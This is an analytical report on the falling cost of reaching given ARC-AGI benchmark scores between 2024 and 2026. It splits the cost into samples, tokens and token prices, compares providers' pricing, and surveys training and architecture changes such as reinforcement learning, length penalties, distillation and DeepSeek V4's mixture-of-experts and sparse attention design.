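| Starting point | Starting cost | Fall to $0.02 | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples, Dec 2024 | $4,560 | 228,000 | 2,100 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples, Dec 2024 | $27 | 1,340 | 87 |
| o4-mini, high effort, Jun 2025 | $0.41 | 20 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | $11.64 | 582 | 22,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort, Jun 2026 | $0.67 | 34 | 1.9 billion |

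The last two rows show why yearly rates calculated from short periods are unreliable. The 34-fold drop in 60 days is the difference between two models from two companies. Raising it to the sixth power to get a yearly rate assumes that the same drop will happen five more times in the next ten months. At that rate, a task that cost 2 cents in July 2026 would cost about a hundredth of a billionth of a dollar by the following July.

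The o4-mini row has the opposite problem. Its starting score was only 58.7%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0%, so the comparison ignores a gain of 30 points. The comparison with the 6-sample run ignores a smaller gain of 13 points, so the cost of a 75.7% score has fallen by at least a factor of 1,340 from that run's price.

The 1,024-sample run is the best comparison because it is the only one that scored close to DeepSeek V4 Flash. But OpenAI tested only 6 and 1,024 samples, and a number in between would have been enough to reach 85%. If the score rose linearly with the logarithm of cost between the two runs, o3-preview would have passed 85% with roughly 340 samples, at about $1,500 per task. Sampling curves usually flatten as they rise, so the actual sample count and cost were probably lower. Starting from $1,500, the cost of reaching 85% fell about 75,000-fold, or roughly 1,100-fold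 per year.

The token price assumed for o3-preview affects the result less than the number of samples does. Pricing the 1,024-sample run at o1's rate instead of o3-pro's lowers the yearly factor from 2,100 to about 1,800. Using the $20,000 per task that Chollet and colleagues gave for this run would raise the factor to about 5,300. Using the six-sample run instead divides the factor by 24.

Rounding also makes small costs imprecise, because a published cost of $0.02 can stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents.

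| Actual final cost | Fall from 1,024-sample run | Yearly factor | Fall from 6-sample run | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cents | 182,000 | 1,800 | 1,070 | 76 |
| 2.0 cents | 228,000 | 2,100 | 1,340 | 87 |
| 1.5 cents | 304,000 | 2,500 | 1,790 | 104 |

The total fall from the larger run could thus be anywhere from 182,000-fold to 304,000-fold, so "about 200,000-fold" is safer than "228,000", which suggests more precision than the data have. Rounding matters less for ARC-AGI-2, where $0.04 means between 3.5 and 4.5 cents.

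Both o3-preview rates are far above the fourfold a year that Ord assumed in January 2025. But his assumption was about the cost of computation, while these rates also include changes in companies' prices.

### The "390-fold in one year" claim

ARC Prize's best-known figure is the 390-fold improvement it announced in December 2025, from o3-preview's larger run to GPT-5.2 Pro. It covers the first of the large steps at 85%.

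The claim compares a demonstration of an unreleased model, priced at another model's token rate, with a released model at its own list price. The scores differ by three points, about one standard error on 100 tasks, so they are close enough to compare. ARC Prize called the result an efficiency improvement, but a price cut would have counted just as much as a reduction in computation.

Vahdati and colleagues think the figure overstates the fall, but it may also understate it. The figure is based on the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was the top of OpenAI's range, and a cheaper model might also have scored near 88%. On ARC-AGI-2, IntuitionLabs lists the ordinary GPT-5.2 at 52.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2%. If the gap on ARC-AGI-1 was also small, the ordinary version came close to o3-preview's score for much less than $11.64.

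The cost fell faster than the 390-fold rate. At that rate, a score of about 88% would have cost roughly 25 cents by the end of July 2026, but DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a twelfth of that.

### Who set the frontier at each price

No single company had the best model at every price in mid-2025. At 40 cents or more per task, OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 led the ARC-AGI-1 survey among models on sale. At lower prices, the frontier included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 37 cents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at just under 4 cents, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini at 1 cent. DeepSeek was not on the frontier because its R1 model, which scored 21.2% at 4.6 cents per task, scored lower and cost more than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

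A year later, DeepSeek and Anthropic had the best scores for the price among models with known costs. The next table gives the best ARC-AGI-1 score within each budget, leaving out o3-preview because nobody could buy it.

| Budget per task | June 2025 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 cents | 16.5% (Grok 3 Mini) | 89.0% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| 4 cents | 33.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 89.0% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
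| 50 cents | 60.8% (o3) | 89.0% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| $1 | 60.8% (o3) | 91.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| $3 | 60.8% (o3) | 92.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Scores rose most at the lowest budgets. A budget of 2 cents bought 72 points more than it had a year earlier, while a budget of $3 bought 32 points more. The gain at low budgets was almost as large on ARC-AGI-2, where o4-mini at low effort scored 1.6% for 5 cents in April 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for 4 cents in July 2026.

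DeepSeek V4 Flash also pushed several recent models off the frontier. Inkling had been the cheapest known way to reach 75% for less than a month when DeepSeek scored more than nine points higher at a fifteenth of the cost. Opus 4.8 at low effort also fell off the frontier because it scored one point lower than DeepSeek and cost 34 times as much. Opus's higher-effort settings stayed on the frontier, but they cost 91 cents or more for an extra 2.5 to 3.5 points, which is about one standard error.

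The top of the frontier is harder to reconstruct. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 a week before the DeepSeek result. ARC Prize describes this as competitive with earlier leaders "though at slightly higher cost", so at least one other model had scored about as well for less. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had already outscored every Opus 4.8 setting that ARC Prize could score on ARC-AGI-2. If they were also cheaper, Opus 4.8 was never on the frontier for that benchmark.

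The decline therefore looks smoother at some scores than at others. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of scoring 50% fell through a series of ordinary product releases in the first half of 2025, helped by a price cut. At 85%, and at every score on ARC-AGI-2, known prices have changed only when a new model arrived, each time by a large amount. The latest reduction came from a cheap open-weight model from DeepSeek, whereas the earlier ones came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. Other companies can download an open-weight model, run it themselves and compete on price.

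### Results since July 2026

ARC Prize has since shifted its testing towards ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the benchmark, which it launched in March 2026. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported only ARC-AGI-3 scores and gave costs for whole runs instead of single tasks. The December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are also for ARC-AGI-3. For the older puzzles, the record of dated prices effectively ends with DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, although newer models may well be cheaper at the same scores.

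The most likely candidate is DeepSeek's own successor model, V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026. Franzen (2026), writing in VentureBeat, reports an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens and a much lower rate for recently processed input. He writes that early outside evidence points more to good performance for the price than to a clear lead in ability, and he reports no ARC-AGI result.

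All of V4.1 Flash's prices double at peak hours, so an ARC-AGI run in the afternoon could cost twice as much as an identical run at night. At a few cents per task, that difference exceeds the rounding in ARC Prize's published figures.

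## Did models need less computation, or did tokens get cheaper?

ARC Prize calculates costs from list prices, so a lower cost on its chart could mean that a model used less computation or that the company charged less. Finding out which requires splitting the cost into its parts and checking which ones changed.

### The parts of a cost per task

For a system that writes far more than it reads, the cost is roughly a product of three numbers:

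cost per task = samples × tokens per sample × price per token

This leaves out input tokens, which add little to the cost of ARC puzzles. Two attempts with 6,000 input tokens each would account for about 25 cents of GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64.

The price per token has parts of its own:

price per token = computation per token × cost of computation ÷ share of capacity used ÷ (1 − margin)

Computation per token is the number of arithmetic operations a model performs to write one token. The cost of computation is what those operations would cost on chips running at full capacity. Real chips sit idle at night or while waiting for data, but the provider still pays for them, so the formula divides by the share of their capacity that does useful work. The margin is the share of the price left after these costs, and it is negative if the provider sells at a loss.

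Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens to run on fully used chips. If the provider uses only 40% of its capacity, the cost rises to $2.50, and a 50% margin makes the price $5. If demand then raises utilization to 80% and the provider accepts a 37.5% margin, the price falls to $2 without any change to the model.

The total computation for a task is the number of samples times the tokens per sample times the computation per token. If that total falls and the score doesn't, the curve of score against computation has shifted. Cheaper chips, less idle time on those chips and lower profit margins reduce the price of a task without changing its computation. Better software can shift the curve by skipping unnecessary operations, or lower only the price by reducing idle time.

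### Slopes and shifts

Running the same model on a smaller budget isn't a curve shift either, because the score usually falls along with the cost. One convenient formula for the inference scaling curve is:

logit(score) = a + b × log₁₀(computation per task)

The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of its odds. A score of 75%, for example, has odds of 3 to 1 and a logit of about 1.1. Vahdati and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores themselves rather than to their logits. Their line eventually predicts scores above 100%, which a line fitted to logits cannot do.

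Taking more samples or raising the effort setting moves a system along its curve without changing a or b. If a rises, the whole curve shifts up, and the model does better at every amount of computation. If b rises, the curve gets steeper, and extra computation improves results more than it did before. A steeper curve can start lower, in which case the new model is better only when it uses a lot of computation.

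The slope also determines how much computation a better model saves. At a fixed score and an unchanged slope, a rise in a reduces the computation needed by this factor:

saving = 10^(rise in a ÷ b)

The flatter the curve, the more a given improvement saves.

o3-preview's two runs on the semi-private set give a rough value for b. The odds of a correct answer rose from 3.1 to 7 while the token count rose 170-fold, so b is about 0.36, and each tenfold increase in tokens multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Because the curve is so flat, a new model that doubles the odds at every token count needs only about an eightieth of the computation to reach the same score.

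OpenAI's earlier o1 model had a much steeper curve on the AIME mathematics contest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) repeats Toby Ord's reading of an OpenAI chart, in which 100 times more inference raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. That implies a slope of about 1.4, though the figure is approximate because the chart's computation axis has no numbers. On a curve that steep, doubling the odds of a correct answer would reduce the computation needed for a given score only threefold. The difference in steepness probably explains much of why the cost of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 fell so much further than the cost of 75%, since o3-preview had gone from 75% to 85% by repetition, along a very flat curve.

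Two points can't show that the formula is right, because any curve with two unknowns can be fitted to both. The logit curve reaches 85% at about 270 samples, while a straight line between the same two scores reaches it at about 340.

The slope, b, is also uncertain. If the two scores were independent results on random sets of 100 tasks, its 95% range would be about 0.03 to 0.70. The runs used the same tasks, which should narrow the range. The two public runs that ARC Prize lists give a similar slope of 0.42.

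A slope measured by taking more samples may not apply to longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 costs the same per token at every effort setting, so its cost can stand in for its computation. Its ARC-AGI-1 scores at low and max effort imply a slope of about 0.96, but the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate. If a curve levels off below 100%, the formula also overstates the scores that very large budgets can achieve.

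### From o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $168 per million output tokens. At that price, $11.64 per task buys about 69,000 billed tokens. The 1,024-sample run of o3-preview used 57 million, about 820 times as many.

The price per token rose 2.1-fold between the two models, from the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize uses for o3-preview. The cost still fell 390-fold because the number of tokens fell 820-fold. Pricing o3-preview at o1's $60 instead makes the price increase 2.8-fold but does not change the fall in tokens.

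Most of that fall came from drawing fewer samples. If GPT-5.2 Pro made one run for each of the two permitted attempts, the number of samples fell 512-fold, while the tokens per sample fell only 1.6-fold, from about 56,000 for o3-preview to about 35,000.

Vahdati and colleagues are therefore right that fewer samples explain most of the fall, but wrong that cheaper tokens helped. The models may also have improved. On the fitted curve, o3-preview limited to 69,000 tokens would have scored about 71%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. A model that no longer needs a thousand samples for a high score has a better curve, provided that it has really stopped using them.

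GPT-5.2 Pro costs exactly 12 times as much per token as the ordinary GPT-5.2, for both input and output. As with o1-pro, the higher price may cover samples that OpenAI runs but doesn't bill. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.2 Pro*, mentions "multi-turn model interactions before responding to API requests", which suggests that the model does some work users don't see. The page doesn't explain how OpenAI counts that work.

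ARC-AGI-2 results fit this suspicion. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the ordinary model scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task and Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72. At list prices, those costs correspond to about 136,000 tokens for the ordinary model and 94,000 for Pro, whose tokens cost 12 times as much. Pro ran at a lower effort setting, which could explain its smaller token count but not its higher price per token.

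If GPT-5.2 Pro's entire price premium pays for hidden samples, its ARC-AGI-1 run used the equivalent of about 830,000 ordinary tokens per task, a 69-fold fall from o3-preview. If the premium is all profit margin, the fall in tokens per task was 820-fold.

The ordinary GPT-5.2 is a useful check because its lower price leaves less room for unbilled work. OpenAI lists it at 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1, within about a point of o3-preview's best score. If it was cheaper than Pro by the same ratio as on ARC-AGI-2, it cost about $1.40 per task and used about 100,000 tokens, roughly 570 times fewer than o3-preview. Its price of $14 per million output tokens is between the $8 and $40 that OpenAI charged for the released o3 at different times. These prices give no reason to think that each GPT-5.2 token takes hundreds of times more computation, so most of the fall in tokens was probably a real curve shift.

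### Fewer but dearer tokens on FrontierMath

Epoch AI reports that o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million in December. This comparison is cleaner because both models were commercially available and neither was a Pro version.

o4-mini used 8.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2, but its run cost only about three times as much. At $14 per million tokens, GPT-5.2's run cost about $70, so o4-mini's cost around $200, or a little under $5 per million tokens. The price per token therefore roughly tripled, which cancelled much of the saving from using fewer tokens.

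A larger model could explain both changes. Epoch AI notes that models have become better at reasoning within a single forward pass, the calculations that normally produce one token, and that this may require more parameters. A larger model can skip steps that a smaller one has to write out, but it does more arithmetic per token. If the price difference between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 reflects computation alone, the computation for a 27% score fell about threefold, not 8.6-fold. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

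The ratio also depends on the score at which the models are compared. At 27%, o4-mini was at a high effort setting, where extra tokens tend to add little to the score. GPT-5.2 was at a low setting and could still reach 40.3% at its maximum. The saving might be smaller at a lower target that o4-mini could reach without high effort.

### From GPT-5.2 Pro to DeepSeek V4 Flash

The cost per ARC-AGI-1 task fell about 580-fold from GPT-5.2 Pro to V4 Flash 0731 because each token was 600 times cheaper, while the number of billed tokens barely changed. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives V4 Flash 0731's price at release as $0.28 per million output tokens. At 2 cents per task, that comes to about 71,000 tokens, or between 54,000 and 89,000 allowing for rounding. GPT-5.2 Pro billed 69,000.

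On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Flash used about 143,000 tokens, compared with 94,000 for Pro, and scored seven points higher. The ordinary GPT-5.2 used almost as many tokens as V4 Flash.

The cost also fell less suddenly than the prices in the previous section suggest. A survey by Vahdati and colleagues, which runs to February 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for 17 cents per task. That is cheaper than either Opus 4.8 or Inkling, so the lowest known cost of a 75% score was already 17 cents by then.

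A 600-fold fall in price can still include a large curve shift, because the price covers computation per token. Pro costs 12 times as much as the ordinary GPT-5.2, which costs 50 times as much as V4 Flash. The 12-fold gap may reflect hidden samples, and the 50-fold gap may partly reflect model size. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, and computation per token rises roughly in proportion to the number used. For size alone to explain the 50-fold gap, GPT-5.2 would have to use about 650 billion parameters per token. A tenfold difference in size combined with a fivefold difference in markup would produce the same gap.

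DeepSeek's own previous model is a much better test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared V4 Flash 0731 with the V4 Flash that DeepSeek released in April. The two have the same architecture, number of active parameters and launch price, but the new model scored 50 on the company's Intelligence Index, up from 40. Joos (2026), in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that the new model also used 12% fewer tokens. Price, chips and model size can't explain the gain, because both models share them. DeepSeek attributes it largely to a new round of fine-tuning, so this is a curve shift, though it was measured on a mixture of tests that doesn't include ARC-AGI.

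The next table splits each fall in cost the same way. It treats billed tokens as all the tokens and uses ARC Prize's current $80 price for o3-preview.

| Comparison | Cost per task | Billed tokens | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples, to GPT-5.2 Pro | fell 390-fold | fell 820-fold | rose 2.1-fold |
| o4-mini to GPT-5.2, FrontierMath | fell about 3-fold | fell 8.6-fold | rose about 3-fold |
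| GPT-5.2 Pro to V4 Flash | fell 580-fold | about the same | fell 600-fold |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples, to V4 Flash | fell 228,000-fold | fell 800-fold | fell 286-fold |
| o3-preview, 6 samples, to V4 Flash | fell 1,340-fold | fell 4.7-fold | fell 286-fold |

Both the size of the fall in cost and the reason for it depend on which run is used as the baseline. Between the 1,024-sample run and V4 Flash, lower token use and lower token prices contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. Between the 6-sample run and V4 Flash, nearly all of the fall came from lower token prices, although V4 Flash also scored 13 points higher than that run.

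### The same model at different prices

V4 Flash's price did not last. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that DeepSeek raised it on 16 August, about two weeks after the ARC-AGI result, to $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours and half that at other times. The hosting company Doubleword also sells this open-weight model, and charges much less. The same 71,000 tokens have had all of these prices:

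| Seller and terms | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 71,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, at release | $0.28 | 2.0 cents |
| DeepSeek, off-peak from 16 August | $0.66 | 4.7 cents |
| DeepSeek, peak from 16 August | $1.32 | 9.4 cents |
| Doubleword, immediate reply | $0.18 | 1.3 cents |
| Doubleword, reply within 24 hours | $0.09 | 0.6 cents |

The highest price is almost 15 times the lowest, for the same model and the same work. Running the benchmark through DeepSeek in late August would have cost five to nine cents per task.

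Much of this spread seems to come from how busy the chips are. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which are working hours in China. DeepSeek wants customers to move work to quieter times. At its cheapest rate, Doubleword has a day to reply, so it can run the job whenever it has spare chips.

DeepSeek may also have launched V4 Flash below cost, but scarce capacity looks like the better explanation for its price increase. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* links price rises by several Chinese providers to cost pressures across the industry. But Doubleword sells the model for less than DeepSeek's launch price of $0.28, so unless Doubleword is selling at a loss, the launch price was enough to cover an efficient host's costs.

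Prices can fall just as abruptly. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July, the day before V4 Flash 0731 came out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Luna at 90.7% on ARC-AGI-1. If the token count stayed the same, the cost of reaching that score also fell by 80% that day.

OpenAI said it was passing on savings from more efficient production systems, which GPT-5.6 had helped to optimise. That may be true, but it cut the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20%, compared with 80% for Luna. Efficiency gains may have differed between the two models, but DeepSeek's cheap model also competed most directly with Luna. We can't tell from list prices how much of Luna's cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

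### Fewer tokens and a bigger bill

A more efficient model can still cost more to use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what it was then charging for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared the two at maximum effort on two sets of tests.

| | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index |
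|---|---|---|
| Astra's score | same as Sol's | 2 points higher |
| Astra's tokens | about 10% fewer output tokens | about two-thirds fewer |
| Astra's cost per task | 75% higher | about the same |

On the Intelligence Index, Astra used 10% fewer output tokens at 2.5 times the price, which should have raised the cost by 125%, but it rose only 75%. The three-part formula doesn't work here because some of these tests involve long documents or many steps, so input makes up more of the bill. For the increase to be that small, Astra must also have saved on input.

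Sol's price was also temporary. VeitB (2026) announced it as a three-month offer in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and a reply lists the earlier prices as $5 and $30. If Sol returned to those prices, Astra would cost roughly 20% to 40% more than Sol on the Intelligence Index but 20% to 33% less on the coding index, a saving that the promotion on the older model hid.

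The higher price might mean that Astra does more computation per token, but it could also reflect what customers will pay. OpenAI explained an earlier increase this way, saying that it charged 40% more per output token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1 "because it is a more capable model". It also said that GPT-5.2 still cost less for a given quality on several tests because it used fewer tokens. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that the company launched GPT-6 Sol less than three weeks after Astra, at $10 per million output tokens, half the promotional price of the old Sol. OpenAI attributed the lower price to better inference and caching (storing and reusing work on text the model has already read).

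### What outsiders can measure

Anyone with a benchmark bill and a price list can calculate the number of billed tokens. Running one model at several effort settings shows how its score changes with token use, because the price per token stays constant. Comparing the bill before and after a price change isolates the effect of the price, as long as the provider hasn't changed the model without announcing it. How much more outsiders can work out depends largely on whether the model's weights are public.

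| Quantity | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and tokens | Billed tokens only | Full count, if the tester runs the model |
| Computation per token | Provider only | Estimated from active parameters |
| Cost and use of chips | Provider only | Measured on rented chips |
| Margin | Provider only | Bounded by comparing rival hosts |

Even for an open-weight model, these tests measure only the tester's own set-up, not DeepSeek's costs or how busy its chips are. But a tester could run V4 Flash on rented hardware, record the chip time for each ARC task, and repeat the test with its successor on the same machines. List prices and newer chips could not explain any fall in chip time at the same score.

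Such a test isn't possible for the start of the record, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. Breaking down the 390-fold fall in cost would require knowing the sizes of o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro, and how many samples Pro used for each answer. Knowing the number of samples alone would narrow the estimate of the fall in tokens, which now ranges from 69-fold to 820-fold.

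## Which technical changes made the same score cheaper?

Six technical changes have helped models solve tasks with fewer samples, fewer tokens per sample and fewer arithmetic operations per token, and have helped providers run those operations more efficiently.

| Change | What it lowers | Curve shift? | Where the cost goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Samples per task | Yes | Training |
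| Training for short reasoning | Tokens per sample | Yes, if accuracy holds | Training |
| Distillation | Computation per token, often tokens too | Yes | Training the larger model |
| Mixture of experts, sparse attention | Computation per token | Yes | Memory |
| Serving methods | Mostly the cost of running the chips | Mostly no | Engineering |
| Refinement loops | Wasted samples | Only if they replace more sampling | More calls to the model |

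DeepSeek has published detailed designs for its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the sizes or full training recipes of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to their ARC-AGI results. Most of the experiments below used open-weight models on mathematics or code.

### Getting it right in one sample

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at one problem, the program grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct ones.

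Suppose a model finds the right grid in 30% of its samples, and its other samples are spread across many different wrong grids. A single sample is usually wrong, but a vote over a few dozen usually picks the right grid. If training raises the 30% to 90%, one sample is nearly as accurate as the vote.

*AuXSpec* (2026) measured a saving of this kind on a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 85.7% of the problems with 256 samples per problem. Afterwards it solved 88.2% with eight, so it needed at least 32 times fewer samples to match its earlier score. However, the test counts a problem as solved if any sample passes an automatic check. ARC test grids have no such check, so the saving there could be quite different.

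Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets a model solve new problems. In the *AuXSpec* experiment, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved in 256 samples, and lost the ability to solve only one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the opposite with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites an earlier study by Yue and colleagues, in which only 0% to 1% of the problems in two mathematics sets could be solved by the trained model but not by the starting model.

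Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the starting model solves very rarely. A small group of attempts at such a problem often includes no correct answer, so training has nothing to reward, and the rare solution can disappear as training strengthens other behaviours. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that in an idealised model, once different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises average single-attempt accuracy must lower the chance of success on some problem.

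But the average over many attempts does not have to fall. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on the risky problems, and in three training runs this gave higher single-attempt accuracy and many-sample coverage than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning raises scores at small sample counts, but sometimes lowers them at large ones. That loss matters little for cost per task, because few customers pay for 64 attempts. The gain at small sample counts would fit the change from o3-preview's 1,024 samples to GPT-5.2's far lower token costs, but OpenAI has not said how much of that reduction came from reinforcement learning.

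### Writing less before answering

The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is to charge for it during training:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

A larger λ pushes the model harder toward short responses, and the wrong value can make it much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) set λ to 0.005 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

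This happened because the formula gave shorter answers a higher average reward, even though they were wrong more often. The average rose from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4, or about 0.15, to about 0.21.

Better-designed training avoids most of the damage. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cuts off any response that passes a length limit. Combined with other improvements to the training procedure, this shortened output by more than 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) varied the penalty across reasoning steps and cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 at the same accuracy. Models trained with the same penalty for every step did badly on the AIME mathematics contest, probably because hard problems need many steps.

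The same idea produces the effort settings that customers see. DeepSeek's report on its September 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the penalty in full:

penalty = k × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length), up to a cap

k = k₀ × exp(−(effort − lowest effort) ÷ τ)

Effort is a number from 1 to 100 in the model's instructions. The constant k₀ sets the overall pressure towards short answers, and τ sets how quickly that pressure weakens as effort rises. During training, DeepSeek compares each answer only with other answers at the same effort level.

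Raising effort from 25 to 100 lifted V4.1 Flash's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, for about 2.5 times as many tokens. The logit formula gives this a slope of about 1.1, three times o3-preview's slope from drawing more samples. The tests differ, but longer reasoning seems to be the better way to use extra tokens. DeepSeek found that settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy for less than half the tokens.

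Harder tasks benefit more from maximum effort. Between high and maximum effort, the April version of V4 Flash gained less than a point on GPQA Diamond, but its score on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. The July version shows a similar pattern in ARC Prize's results, where its scores at low and maximum effort differ by five points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-2.

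Unlike a lower effort setting, training a model to skip unnecessary steps reduces the cost of reaching a given score. Epoch AI cites Anthropic as an example, saying that Claude Sonnet 4 reasons much more briefly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it doesn't give token counts or describe the training.

### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. The student is usually smaller, so it does less computation per token.

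In the older, off-policy form of distillation, the teacher writes out its reasoning on many problems and the student learns to predict that text. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student sees only the teacher's reasoning, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt, and the teacher scores it by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

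On-policy distillation gives the student model feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives feedback only once per attempt. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers, who reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 hours of chip time using on-policy distillation. Their reinforcement learning run took 17,920 hours. The paper also cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines that reached 70% on the same contest and cut training costs by a factor of 9 to 30. The factor of 9 assumes that the initial teacher-written data already exists.

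A student model can also learn a concise style from its teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter student with an eight-billion-parameter teacher. The student soon wrote shorter responses, and each training step then took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, despite the larger teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains of thought.

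DeepSeek also uses distillation to combine models. According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one model. V4 Flash is therefore not simply a smaller copy of V4 Pro. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models.

A good distilled model, or student, reaches a given score with less computation. Its cost per task doesn't include the cost of the teacher model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the expensive model explores and the distilled one executes. Distillation would also help explain why a cheap model often reaches a score months after an expensive one, though benchmark scores may overstate what distilled models can do.

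### Fewer operations per token: the DeepSeek V4 design

The July update to V4 Flash, which scored 89.0% for two cents, kept the model's design unchanged. That design saves computation in both main parts of each layer. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, and the attention part draws information from earlier tokens.

V4 Flash splits the feed-forward part of each layer into 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. In most layers, a small router scores the 256 experts for each token and runs only the six with the highest scores. Because of this mixture-of-experts design, only 13 billion of the model's 284 billion parameters are active for any one token. At about two operations per active parameter, a token takes roughly 26 billion operations, compared with 568 billion if every parameter were active.

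That 22-fold ratio overstates the benefit, because a model that used all 284 billion parameters on every token would probably score higher. A more useful comparison is with DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. Before any training in reasoning, V4 Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests while using about a third as many parameters per token, although it did worse on a standard mathematics test and one of the two coding tests.

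DeepSeek changed the training data and methods at the same time, so the lower cost can't all be attributed to the design. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem across the industry in *The Price of Progress*. Mixture-of-experts models make up much of the cost-versus-score frontier for open-weight models, except at the lowest scores, but they also tend to be newer, so Gundlach and colleagues don't attribute the models' advantage to their architecture.

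The experts save computation but not memory, because the next token might need any of them and the provider must keep them all loaded. The published model is 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*). Experts also made training less stable, and DeepSeek had to develop two fixes for sudden jumps in the model's error.

Attention becomes the larger expense as a response grows. In a standard model, each new token looks back at every earlier one, so the 35,000th token involves about 35,000 comparisons in each layer. V4 Flash mostly alternates between two cheaper kinds of layer:

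- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every four tokens into one entry. A cheap scoring step then picks the 512 most relevant entries, and full attention runs only on those.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the entries.

Both also look at the latest 128 tokens without compression, so the model doesn't lose nearby detail.

If V4 Flash's 71,000 tokens per ARC task were split equally between two attempts, each would be about 35,000 tokens long. At the end of an attempt, a compressed sparse layer would score about 8,900 entries and read 512 of them, while a heavily compressed layer would read about 280.

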